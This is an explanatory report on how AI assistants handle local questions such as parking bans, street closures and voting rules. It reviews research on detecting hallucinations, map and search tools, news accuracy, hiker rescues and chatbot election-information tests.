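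In their study of legal questions in three cities, Curran and colleagues sampled each model ten times per question and counted how often its most common response appeared. Across all the models, the rank correlation between this count and the hallucination rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean that hallucinations always become rarer as agreement rises. It was −0.93 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and −0.88 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only −0.60 for GPT-4o. The correlation is based on hallucination rates for groups of answers, from those with no repeats to those where all ten matched, so it overstates how well agreement would identify individual hallucinations. Curran and colleagues also treated responses as different if they stated the same rule in different words.

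Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer. Kalai and colleagues tested a version that needs less on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
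|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also removed some correct ones. Many wrong answers were consistent, so they passed the check. Among the answers that passed, about 13% were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro and about 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.

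Comparing samples can also mislead when a question has several right answers. If a visitor asks where residents park, the model may name the Pontiac lot in one sample and the Sears lot in another, and both may be correct. The check works better for questions with a single answer, such as the hours of a ban.

Another way to detect guessing is to change the question slightly and see whether the answer changes. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time, and counted any change of answer as an abstention. Across four small models and four benchmarks, this cut the share of wrong answers from 40.3% to 20.1%, but it also discarded correct answers to about 9% of the questions. The models rarely chose "I don't know" and mostly switched from one wrong answer to another, so a changed answer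 was a better sign of guessing than an "I don't know".

This method needs only two queries, but the evidence is narrow. All four models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the gains shrank as accuracy rose. A visitor's question also has no list of options, so a developer could reword the question instead, for example by asking "When does the overnight ban on Mill Street start?" and then "Is it legal to park on Mill Street at 3 a.m.?", but *Second Guess* did not test this.

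### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

A model produces a probability for each word or part of a word it writes, so a developer can estimate the model's confidence from a single answer with almost no extra computation. Some companies don't make these probabilities available.

The usual method averages word probabilities over the whole answer, which can hide a guess. Suppose an answer about the parking ban has twelve words. Ten have a probability of 0.99, and the other two, the hours "2" and "6", have a probability of 0.3 each. The geometric mean is about 0.81, which looks fairly confident, although the model gave this pair of hours a probability of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For local answers, checking the probabilities of the hours, names and section numbers separately makes more sense.

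Later training can also make the probabilities less informative. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested a method that abstains when the model's probabilities are unusually spread out. It helped with the original models but lost most of its benefit after the researchers trained two of them further on multiple-choice questions, because the extra training made those models more confident.

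A developer can instead ask the model how sure it is. This takes one short extra query and works with any model, but the replies are not very reliable. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probabilities did. It still helped predict when a model would abstain, so it seems to reflect something the probabilities miss. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on LocalBench's county questions.

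*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how often each signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, a measure called AUROC. A coin flip would score 0.50.

| Signal | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | Simple Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
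| Agreement in meaning across samples | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Xu and colleagues' internal signal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The internal signal measures how much the model's stored knowledge changes its activity from layer to layer. It did best on all four datasets, but it had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from them. It also requires access to the model's internals. Among the simpler signals, none was best on every dataset. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, so the exact figures may not apply to the models behind major assistants.

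TruthfulQA is the most interesting dataset for local questions because it asks about common misconceptions. Agreement scored below chance on it, meaning the model was slightly more consistent when it was wrong. This could happen with a parking rule if several pages repeat the same outdated hours. Stated confidence did better than the other simple signals on TruthfulQA, but was at or near chance on Natural Questions and Simple Questions.

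### Conformal abstention

All these signals produce a score, and a developer still has to decide how high it must be before the assistant answers. Conformal abstention sets the cut-off using questions with known answers, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the version by Xu and colleagues, the developer runs the model on these questions, records its uncertainty on each, and picks a cut-off that lets it answer a chosen share of them. The guarantee is that

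share of given answers that are correct ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Here n is the number of test questions, c is the number the model got right, 1 − α is the share it should answer, and 1 − β is roughly the share of its correct answers that fall on the "answer" side of the cut-off. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions about parking rules and the model gets 500 right. The developer sets the cut-off so that the model answers half of the questions, and 400 of the 500 correct answers fall on the "answer" side. The bound is then 0.8/0.501 × 0.5, or about 80%. If new questions resemble the test questions, at least about 80% of the answers the assistant gives should be correct.

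If the uncertainty score doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, the method keeps half of each, and the bound falls to about 50%, the model's ordinary accuracy. The formula also uses the model's accuracy on the test questions as its true accuracy, so with 1,000 questions the result could be off by a few percentage points.

For local questions, the larger problem is that the guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the old ones. If a developer sets the cut-off using questions about Chicago and New York, the guarantee doesn't apply to questions about a village. It also doesn't apply if many towns have changed their rules since the developer collected the answers. The guarantee is also an average, so an assistant can meet it overall while getting almost every question about small towns wrong. To cover villages properly, a developer would need a large set of questions about villages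 with recently checked answers, which is expensive because someone has to phone the village clerks to check them.

### When the model is sure of the wrong rule

None of these studies tested whether a model can detect that the rule it gives is outdated or belongs to another town. The signals would probably miss both errors, because they measure how strongly the model favours an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

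Suppose the village changed its ban from 2–6 a.m. to midnight–6 a.m. last year, and the model's training text contains twenty older pages with the old hours. The model would probably give the old hours in all ten samples, assign them a high probability, express confidence in them, and keep the same answer when the question changes. The results could look the same if the model borrowed the rule of a better-known town nearby. Asking GPT-4.1 again might not have corrected its mistake about Rye.

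The signals should work better when the model has stored nothing specific and many answers seem plausible, as with a section number or the clerk's phone number. They may also help when the visitor doesn't name the town, since different samples may assume Mill Streets in different towns. But if nearly every village in the region has the same parking hours, a model could consistently give those hours even if it has stored nothing about this village.

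One simple check would be to ask the model the same question about a town that doesn't exist. If it gives the same hours just as confidently, it is probably relying on the general pattern. This check would not catch an outdated rule, because the model would have learned it from real pages about the village.

The signals are therefore more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than when to give one. If ten samples give four different sets of hours, the assistant has good reason not to state any of them. Even if all ten agree, it still needs to check the village's current ordinance before telling a visitor that the car is safe. It always needs current information to answer a question about tonight's closure.

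## Looking up places and current conditions

To find out whether Mill Street is open tonight, an assistant has to work out which Mill Street the visitor means, choose a tool, fetch a result, judge whether it covers that street on that night, and write an answer. An early mistake is hard to spot in the final answer, because a model that has fetched the wrong town's notice can still summarise it accurately and link to it.

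### Working out which place the user means

An app can pass a phone's coordinates to the assistant. For example, developers can connect Google's Gemini models to Google Maps and include the user's latitude and longitude with a request. The Maps tool uses the coordinates for "near me" questions, but they are unlikely to affect a search for a specific place. "Where can I park near me?" should find lots in the village, while "Can I park on Mill Street?" could bring up a better-known Mill Street elsewhere. The model can reduce this risk by adding the town and state to its query.

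The user may also be asking about somewhere other than the phone's location. Visitors often plan trips from home, so someone asking about Mill Street may mean one 200 miles away, not the one nearby. If the user mentioned the village's carnival earlier in the conversation, that is better evidence than the phone's coordinates. If nothing identifies the town, the assistant has to ask which one the user means.

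### Choosing a tool

Map tools work very well for questions about where things are. *LimoBench* tested GPT-6 Luna with and without Limo, a set of 12 map tools built by the same researchers. With the tools, Luna's score on the 70 plainly worded questions rose from 3.1% to 99.3%. In a comparison of several companies' models, scores with Limo ranged from 92.2% to 100%. The tools added about 0.2 seconds to Luna's average response time and roughly doubled the cost, to about 0.04 cents per question.

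To answer the question about the five supermarkets nearest to a school, the model sends the school's name to a tool that finds places by name. The tool returns matches, each with an identifier. The model then passes the school's identifier to a second tool, along with the number five and the map's tag for supermarkets. The database measures the distances and returns the five nearest, so the model can list them without having to recall where they are or calculate a distance.

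The map also stores each place as a separate record with a location and tags, so software can select every supermarket without reading any prose. When a step fails, Limo returns an error message that explains how to correct the request. Its search tool accepts only a place that the model has already identified, so a misspelt school name produces an error instead of a believable list of supermarkets near some other school. A model from the company MiniMax averaged 0.60 failed requests per question and still scored 99.7%.

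The tools have to match the question, though. With two other sets of map tools, running on the same map data, Luna scored only 50.8% and 75.8%. One set had no routing tool. It let Luna write its own database queries, which could in principle fill some of the gaps, but Luna still got every routing question wrong. The other set had no tool for finding pairs of nearby places, and Luna scored zero on those questions. The comparison somewhat favours Limo, because the same researchers designed the benchmark and gave Limo a tool for each of the benchmark's seven operations.

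For the visitor, a map tool could find car parks within walking distance of Mill Street, but it would not help with the winter ban or tonight's closure. An assistant with only a map tool could therefore answer the know-how part of the question quite well but would have to leave the rest unanswered.

*LimoBench* also leaves out many of the words people use to describe places, such as "downtown", "family-friendly" and "quiet", because no single answer to a question containing them is clearly correct. For example, it would not include a request for quiet parking near downtown. It does include 12 questions with nicknames and descriptions, such as one about the direction from "B-Dubs" to Purdue's basketball arena. Luna scored between 95.8% and 100% on these, depending on its reasoning effort, and two of its three mistakes came from picking the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle.

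A more serious limit is that the correct answers come from the same copy of OpenStreetMap that the tools search. The 99.3% therefore measures how well the model reads the map, not whether the map matches the town. A model would be marked correct for recommending a car park that closed last spring if no volunteer had removed it from the map. OpenStreetMap's coverage varies by region, and a village with few volunteers could easily have more errors of this kind than a university city.

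### Fetching the right page

Web search can find facts that no map contains, but it is less reliable. In LocalBench, Gao and colleagues tested two models on questions about US counties, with and without search.

| Model | Non-numerical, no search | Non-numerical, with search | Numerical, no search | Numerical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

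The abstract reports a much larger gain for Gemini, 13.6 percentage points. That figure matches the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 43.2% without search. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score by 4.3 points. The paper's reported gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions seems to come from the same comparison between different models, since search did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on those questions.

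Greater caution explains only part of GPT-4.1's 11.4-point fall on the non-numerical questions. With search, the model answered 92.9% of these questions instead of all of them. Even if the overall score counted every unanswered question as wrong, the model got only about 38% of the questions it answered right, compared with 47% without search. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model handled the retrieved text badly. Another possibility is that search often missed the local article or Reddit thread behind the question and returned something on a similar subject, which the model then used instead of making a reasonable guess. Search did make both models' stated confidence a better guide to whether they were right, though still a rough one.

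Those models date from 2025, and newer assistants are much better at finding recent facts, at least when the press has covered them widely. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. Each question asked for a detail, such as a figure, a name or a location, from a BBC News article published that day. The questions were drawn from six regional BBC services and written in each service's own language. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On the questions from the US and Canada, switching off search lowered the scores by 31 to 46 percentage points.

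Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish services, but only 79.3% for the Hindi service. Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, the five strongest chatbots were wrong about 16% of the time in Hindi and 5–8% of the time in the other languages.

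The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers looked for the cause in the search results. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, though it received only 3.1% of the citations. Across the whole study, nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

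Some of the gap may come from how Suzgun and colleagues ran the test. They sent every question from servers in the United States, which could have moved English pages higher in the results. BBC Hindi also published more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every region. Comparing stories on the same subject narrowed the gap but did not close it.

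The weakness on local stories matters more for Mill Street than the language does, because a winter closure in a town of 4,000 is very local news. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, the researchers attributed 38.8% to searches that found nothing sufficiently relevant. These failures clustered around very local details, and in Hindi they often involved village incidents or local government business.

The test was also easier than a visitor's question in two ways. First, the BBC is a prominent site and other outlets often carry the same facts, whereas a street closure may appear in only one notice. Second, the chatbots chose from five options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy dropped from 86.9% to about 70%.

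Some pages are public but closed to AI companies. The BBC restricts automated access to its site and has threatened legal action against AI firms that copy its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Suzgun and colleagues think the difference probably reflects the companies' policies as much as the quality of their search. If a small-town newspaper has similar restrictions, an assistant that respects them could miss the only report of a closure, even though the visitor could open the page in a browser.

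### Judging whether the result fits the question

Another 32.7% of the wrong answers in the news study came from a page on the right topic with different details. A chatbot asked about all imports might accurately report a page's figure for crude oil imports. These errors are hard for a user to notice because the answer agrees with the page it cites. Similarly, the visitor might get a correct summary of the county's snow emergency, which doesn't apply to village streets.

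Chatbots also confused the date of an event with the date of the article about it, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. An assistant could similarly mistake the date when the village posted a closure for the date when the closure begins. Chatbots sometimes dropped qualifiers too, such as whether a measure was proposed or already in force. That accounted for only 1.5% of errors, but someone asking about a parking ban needs to know whether it is in force yet.

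Before using a page, an assistant should check that it names the right town and state, covers the street in question, and applies on the night of the visit. If the page fails any of these checks, the assistant should search again or treat that part of the question as unanswered. Most of this is simple reading, which current models do well. In the news study, misreading a correct source caused only 3.3% of the errors.

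The user's question may contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with questions from the US and Canada, changing one detail in each so that it no longer matched the news. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, and one of the options described the nine people who had died. The researchers also added an option for insufficient information. The four chatbots scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days. The table shows their scores on 100 altered questions.

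| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than random guessing, which would score about 17%, and accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually noticed the false detail but often chose a wrong option anyway. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without mentioning the false detail.

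The drop probably overstates how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer, because the researchers designed the altered questions to mislead, and most people's questions aren't misleading. Still, visitors are especially likely to get local details wrong. Someone might ask "What time does Mill Street reopen after the parade?" when Mill Street never closes and the parade goes along Main Street. An assistant that accepts the premise will search for a reopening time and may find the one for Main Street. It would do better to check first whether Mill Street closes at all.

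### Writing the answer from what was found

A model can also find the right page and then misreport it. In 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot replaced what the source reported with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, although its overall accuracy was high. Some of these changes looked helpful, such as rounding 35.76 kilometres to 40. A model could similarly change a village's unusual parking hours of 1 to 5 a.m. to the more common 2 to 6.

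Citations don't reliably show that a chatbot has avoided these problems. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in only 84.7% but ranked third. Across the six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right, though six chatbots are too few to rule one out. A link is still useful because the visitor can open it and look for the town's name and the date.

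### Opening times and other live information

For conditions that change during the day, an assistant needs an up-to-date source. According to Google, its Maps connection gives Gemini access to live data on more than 250 million places, including current business hours and the status of electric-car charging stations. Google says a model can also use details such as how busy a place usually is, whether it has a free car park, and fuel prices. PPC Land's *Google Maps grounding reaches general availability in Vertex AI*, a trade-press report, also lists temporary closures.

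"Live" information is updated at different rates, however. Charger status has to be nearly immediate to be useful, whereas PPC Land describes the information on opening hours and temporary closures as updated daily. Daily updates are fine for a café that has shut for the month, but they could easily miss a decision at 4 p.m. to clear a car park that evening. Most of these details also describe businesses and other destinations rather than streets. To learn that Mill Street is closed for one night, the assistant would need a road-closure feed that includes the village, or the village's own notice.

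AI assistants can get even basic facts about businesses wrong, but most figures on how often they do come from firms with something to sell. Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong* reports two tests by Searchable, a marketing firm. In the first, Searchable asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 13,365 questions about 165 London businesses and found a basic fact wrong or missing for 93% of the businesses. The answers included at least one false fact about half of the smaller businesses and 32% of the larger ones. In the second test, which used over 72,000 questions about UK high-street shops, the answers included at least one false fact about 64% of the retailers.

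These headline figures sound worse than they are, because the more questions a firm asks about a business, the more likely it is to find an error. In the second test, one answer in 16 was wrong. If errors were spread at random, asking 16 questions about a shop would turn up at least one error 64% of the time (1 − (15/16)¹⁶). The error rate per answer, which is more useful to someone with a single question, was 4% for ChatGPT, 5% for Gemini and 10% for Perplexity.

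The chatbots gave the wrong postcode about one time in ten, even when the question named the town, which is more worrying for local questions. This suggests they sometimes confused branches or similarly named shops. However, Searchable benefits if businesses worry about such errors. The restaurant study by Chen and colleagues is better evidence of errors about local businesses, but it covered only stored knowledge.

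When an assistant looks up a business, it may find conflicting hours on the shop's website, its Google listing and an old directory page. Search Engine Journal lists such conflicts among the clearest causes of wrong answers. The assistant can't always tell which page is right, but it can notice that they disagree, and the disagreement is worth mentioning to the user when the shop closes in an hour.

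### Walkers and travellers who relied on chatbots

The best-reported harm from wrong or incomplete local advice has happened on mountains. At the end of August 2026, three inexperienced hikers were stranded on Mount Shasta in California after relying heavily on Gemini for their route and packing list. Gemini's packing list had far less food and water than they needed, according to the sheriff's office, quoted in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). They reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time to turn back, lost the route in the dark and spent the night in a canyon. Climbing rangers reached them in the morning.

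Gemini was only part of the cause. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes other mistakes the hikers made, including overestimating their fitness and continuing to climb in the late afternoon. It is unclear whether Gemini looked anything up. A general packing list for an eight-hour hike could suit a fitter group in good conditions and still leave these three short of water.

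Other cases on the same mountain look more like failed lookups. The manager of the local climbing rangers told Peterson about a woman who camped beside a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had told her she could. His team also met a man at a trailhead with an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. The camper's sign was better evidence than anything an assistant could have looked up. A visitor to Mill Street should likewise believe a temporary no-parking sign over an assistant's answer, even if that answer comes from a recent page.

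A sensible plan can also fail because of current conditions. In April 2025, a rescue team in British Columbia helped two hikers who had become unsteady while descending Unnecessary Mountain in snow. The team then warned people not to rely on ChatGPT or Google Maps for navigation in the backcountry, according to The Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025). A route that is safe in August may be under snow in April, so even an accurate description of the trail is not enough to establish whether it is safe now.

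News reports sometimes blame AI too readily. In October 2026, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain, also in British Columbia, and early coverage said he had planned his route with Claude. *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026) reported that the teenager disputed this. He said he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, and had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack.

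More people are using AI to plan trips, but rescue numbers don't yet show an effect. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who say they use it for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, the park's superintendent told Peterson. Rescuers on Mount Shasta were having an average year. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. At that pace, 2026 would end well below 2025 and close to 2024. But these totals include every kind of emergency, so they could hide a small rise in accidents caused by bad AI advice. They also leave out people who avoided a dangerous route because of a chatbot's advice.

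## Looking up local rules

The parking ordinance should be the easiest of the three parts of the visitor's question to look up, because the village publishes it and seldom changes it. But the visitor's car could still be towed even if everything in the assistant's summary of the village's page is correct, because the summary may leave out an exception or other rules may cover the same parking space.

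### Several rules for one parking space

Suppose the village bans street parking from 2 to 6 a.m. in winter. State law may also forbid parking near a hydrant at any hour. The county may set the rules for one end of Mill Street because it maintains that stretch, and a landlord may decide who can use the lot behind a building. The visitor has to comply with every rule that covers the spot, so a page showing that the village allows parking there at 8 p.m. doesn't prove that the visitor can park there then.

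Sometimes one rule replaces another instead of adding to it. A court can strike down part of a state law, or a legislature can suspend a permanent rule for a few years. An assistant that finds two conflicting rules has to work out which one is in force, and the page with the older rule may not mention the newer one.

Many rules also start or end on fixed dates. An October article that says visitors can park on Mill Street overnight is correct only until the winter ban begins. Exceptions cause more trouble because a summary can omit them without saying anything false. "The overnight ban ends on April 15" may describe the ordinance accurately, but a driver who relies on it could still be parked illegally during a snow emergency on April 20.

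An assistant can answer many questions about places from a single map database, but it has no equivalent for local law. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* notes that ordinances are scattered across platforms that companies designed for people to browse. The LOCUS collection contains codes from 9,239 cities and counties, nearly all the codes that are publicly available, but any such copy goes out of date as councils pass new ordinances.

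Models that can search do somewhat worse on local questions than on national ones. *CIVI* (2026) used about 4,100 questions about government to test search agents, which look for information online before answering. On average they got 65.6% of national questions right, 62.6% of state or provincial ones and 56.7% of municipal ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 percentage points lower on municipal questions than on national ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher, so the drop is avoidable. *CIVI* suggests that models have learned from too few authoritative local sources. The municipal questions may also have been harder in other ways.

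### Six chatbots on voting rules in ten states

The most detailed recent test of how chatbots handle rules is about voting. Like parking rules, voting rules vary between states and often between counties, depend on deadlines and have many exceptions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 with web search switched on. It was published that September by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation.

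For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Arizona?", and five leading questions that repeated false or misleading claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 answers. Before grading the answers to the ordinary questions, they used official sources to compile a full reference answer for each question, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then assigned each answer to a category.

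In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. The other 29% fell into three categories, whose shares add up to 28% because of rounding.

| Category | Share | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 16% | The main point is right, but a voter who relied on the answer could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or have to leave without voting | No mention that a voter without ID can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming eligibility |
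| Outdated | 6% | Old dates or recently changed laws, given as current | Arizona's primary on August 4, although the state had moved it to July 21 |
| Inaccurate | 6% | A contradiction of the reference answer, or an invented requirement, deadline, document or contact | Election Day on November 4, 2026, instead of November 3 |

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could seriously mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because by their definition an incomplete answer could also cause someone to lose their vote. But some of the incomplete answers only left out details useful to a voter.

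Four questions drew the most wrong answers, with 7 to 9 of the 12 answers to each outdated or inaccurate. One asked how long an Arizona voter has to fix a mail ballot if officials can't match the signature. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after Election Day at least once. A temporary law had changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026, so the old answer could become correct again after that. For the election on November 3, 2026, the law moved the deadline from Tuesday, November 10, to Sunday, November 8.

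For Pennsylvania, all six chatbots gave the answer, in at least one language, that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. This error is fairly harmless to someone who hasn't posted the ballot yet, since they will write the date. Someone who has already posted an undated ballot may wrongly think they have lost their vote. A more dangerous error, which came up repeatedly, was the claim that anyone may return another voter's ballot. Some states restrict this, and breaking the rule can be a crime.

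The chatbots could usually find an exception to a rule when asked about it, but they often left it out otherwise. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an ID number on their ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked what happens if a voter leaves the digits out, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. A visitor who asks "Can I park on Mill Street?" has the same problem, because they don't know to ask about snow emergencies.

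### Differences between models and languages

The table shows the share of ordinary questions that each chatbot answered accurately and completely in English, and how much that share fell in Spanish.

| Model | English | Drop in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 23 |
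| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

Some states were hard for every model, while others were hard mainly for the weaker ones. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. In North Carolina, scores ranged from 27% to 87%. De la Fuente and colleagues take the Arizona scores as a sign that current information was hard to find, and the North Carolina scores as a sign that the models differed in ability. That seems reasonable, although the current signature deadline can't have been impossible to find, since Gemini avoided the outdated one.

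The number and type of sources a chatbot cited did not show how accurate it was. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, and Gemini cited about three times as many sources. Suzgun and colleagues also found no clear link between citations and accuracy in their test on the news. However, only about a third of answers without any citations were complete (fewer than one in ten in Spanish), probably because the chatbot had not searched. A lack of citations is therefore a useful warning sign.

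Across all six models, accuracy was 55% in Spanish, 16 points lower than in English. About 64% of the drop came from incomplete answers, though outdated and inaccurate answers also rose from 12% to 18%. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones and drew on a similar mix of sources, so neither seems to explain the gap. Literal translation was part of the problem, since some answers confused polling places with county election offices. Even for a basic question, "Can I vote by mail?", the share of complete answers fell from about 77% in English to 42% in Spanish.

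The chatbots did much better on the leading questions. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones, and agreed with it in only 1% and 2%. They did best on claims about past election fraud, which journalists have covered extensively. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to very local claims that nobody has fact-checked. A visitor's mistaken belief that the festival suspends the parking ban is that kind of claim.

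### What the voting study can show about parking

The researchers asked each question only once, so chance could easily explain the five-point spread among the four weaker models, but it is very unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's 23-point lead over Grok. They tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the companies' own apps, and tested Muse Spark by hand in Meta's chatbot. Analysts regraded a sample of 300 answers to check consistency, but the researchers don't report how often the grades matched.

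The choice of states probably made the results worse than a national average. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states partly for their recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, which make outdated answers more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic have since partnered with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, and the June answers may not fully reflect those partnerships.

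Questions about small-town parking are harder in other ways. Officials, nonprofits and journalists put far more work into explaining elections than parking rules. Only two of the 150 ordinary questions in English named a county or town, so the study mainly tests state rules. It is good evidence that search doesn't stop chatbots from leaving out exceptions or repeating outdated rules, but its 29% figure can't be used as an error rate for village ordinances.

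### Election tests from 2024

Chatbots have improved a great deal since the best-known test from the 2024 election. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate, 38% incomplete and 40% harmful. An answer could fall into more than one group.

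Seven teams asked where to vote in a ZIP code they knew, and Gemini got six of the seven wrong. For 19121, a mostly Black area of North Philadelphia, it answered, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121." Gemini may have mistaken the ZIP code for a precinct number, but a voter could have concluded that they had nowhere to vote. The raters unanimously judged the answer harmful. GPT-4 did best on these questions because it linked to official sites instead of trying to list polling places.

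All five models' answers about how to register to vote in Nevada were inaccurate. Four left out same-day registration, which the state has offered since 2019, and gave deadlines weeks before the election. Llama 2's answer included it but wrongly listed proof of residency as a requirement, when a driver's licence is enough. According to Nevada's secretary of state, who took part in the test, someone who relied on these answers close to the election would not have voted.

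The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, ran a similar test of five chatbots on voting with a disability. More than a third of the answers contained false information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12% in the 2026 study, because the questions, raters and definitions all differ. Meta also objected that the public didn't use Llama 2 in the form Proof News tested, and that its consumer chatbot referred users to official sources for most of the same questions. The improvement is probably still real. In 2024, one of Llama 2's answers was that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Most of the 2026 errors that de la Fuente and colleagues describe involve recent changes or missing exceptions, although Muse Spark still got the date of Election Day wrong twice.

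### Voter guides for individual addresses

A ballot combines national, state and local races, and the voter's address determines which ones appear. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested whether chatbots could compile these races in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, an investigation for The Washington Post. They gave six chatbots addresses from every US county, asked for all the races and candidates, and collected more than 3,000 guides.

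In 48% of the guides, the chatbot didn't say which congressional district the address was in, although every voter had a House race on the ballot. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. So about 41% of all guides named the right district and 11% named the wrong one. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, a November Futurism article on the investigation, Wilkins (2026) gives 48% as the error rate, which treats a missing district as a wrong one.

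Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually gave none. A chatbot can therefore have a low error rate because it rarely answers, which matters when comparing chatbots. Leaving the district out of a guide is also less useful than admitting that the chatbot couldn't identify it, because a voter may not notice that the House race is missing.

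Some guides listed the wrong races or candidates. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. For a Wyoming address, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm", then listed as Senate candidates two people who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. For a Maryland address, Google's AI Mode gave the neighbouring district and listed that district's congressman as a candidate, although he had announced his retirement in January.

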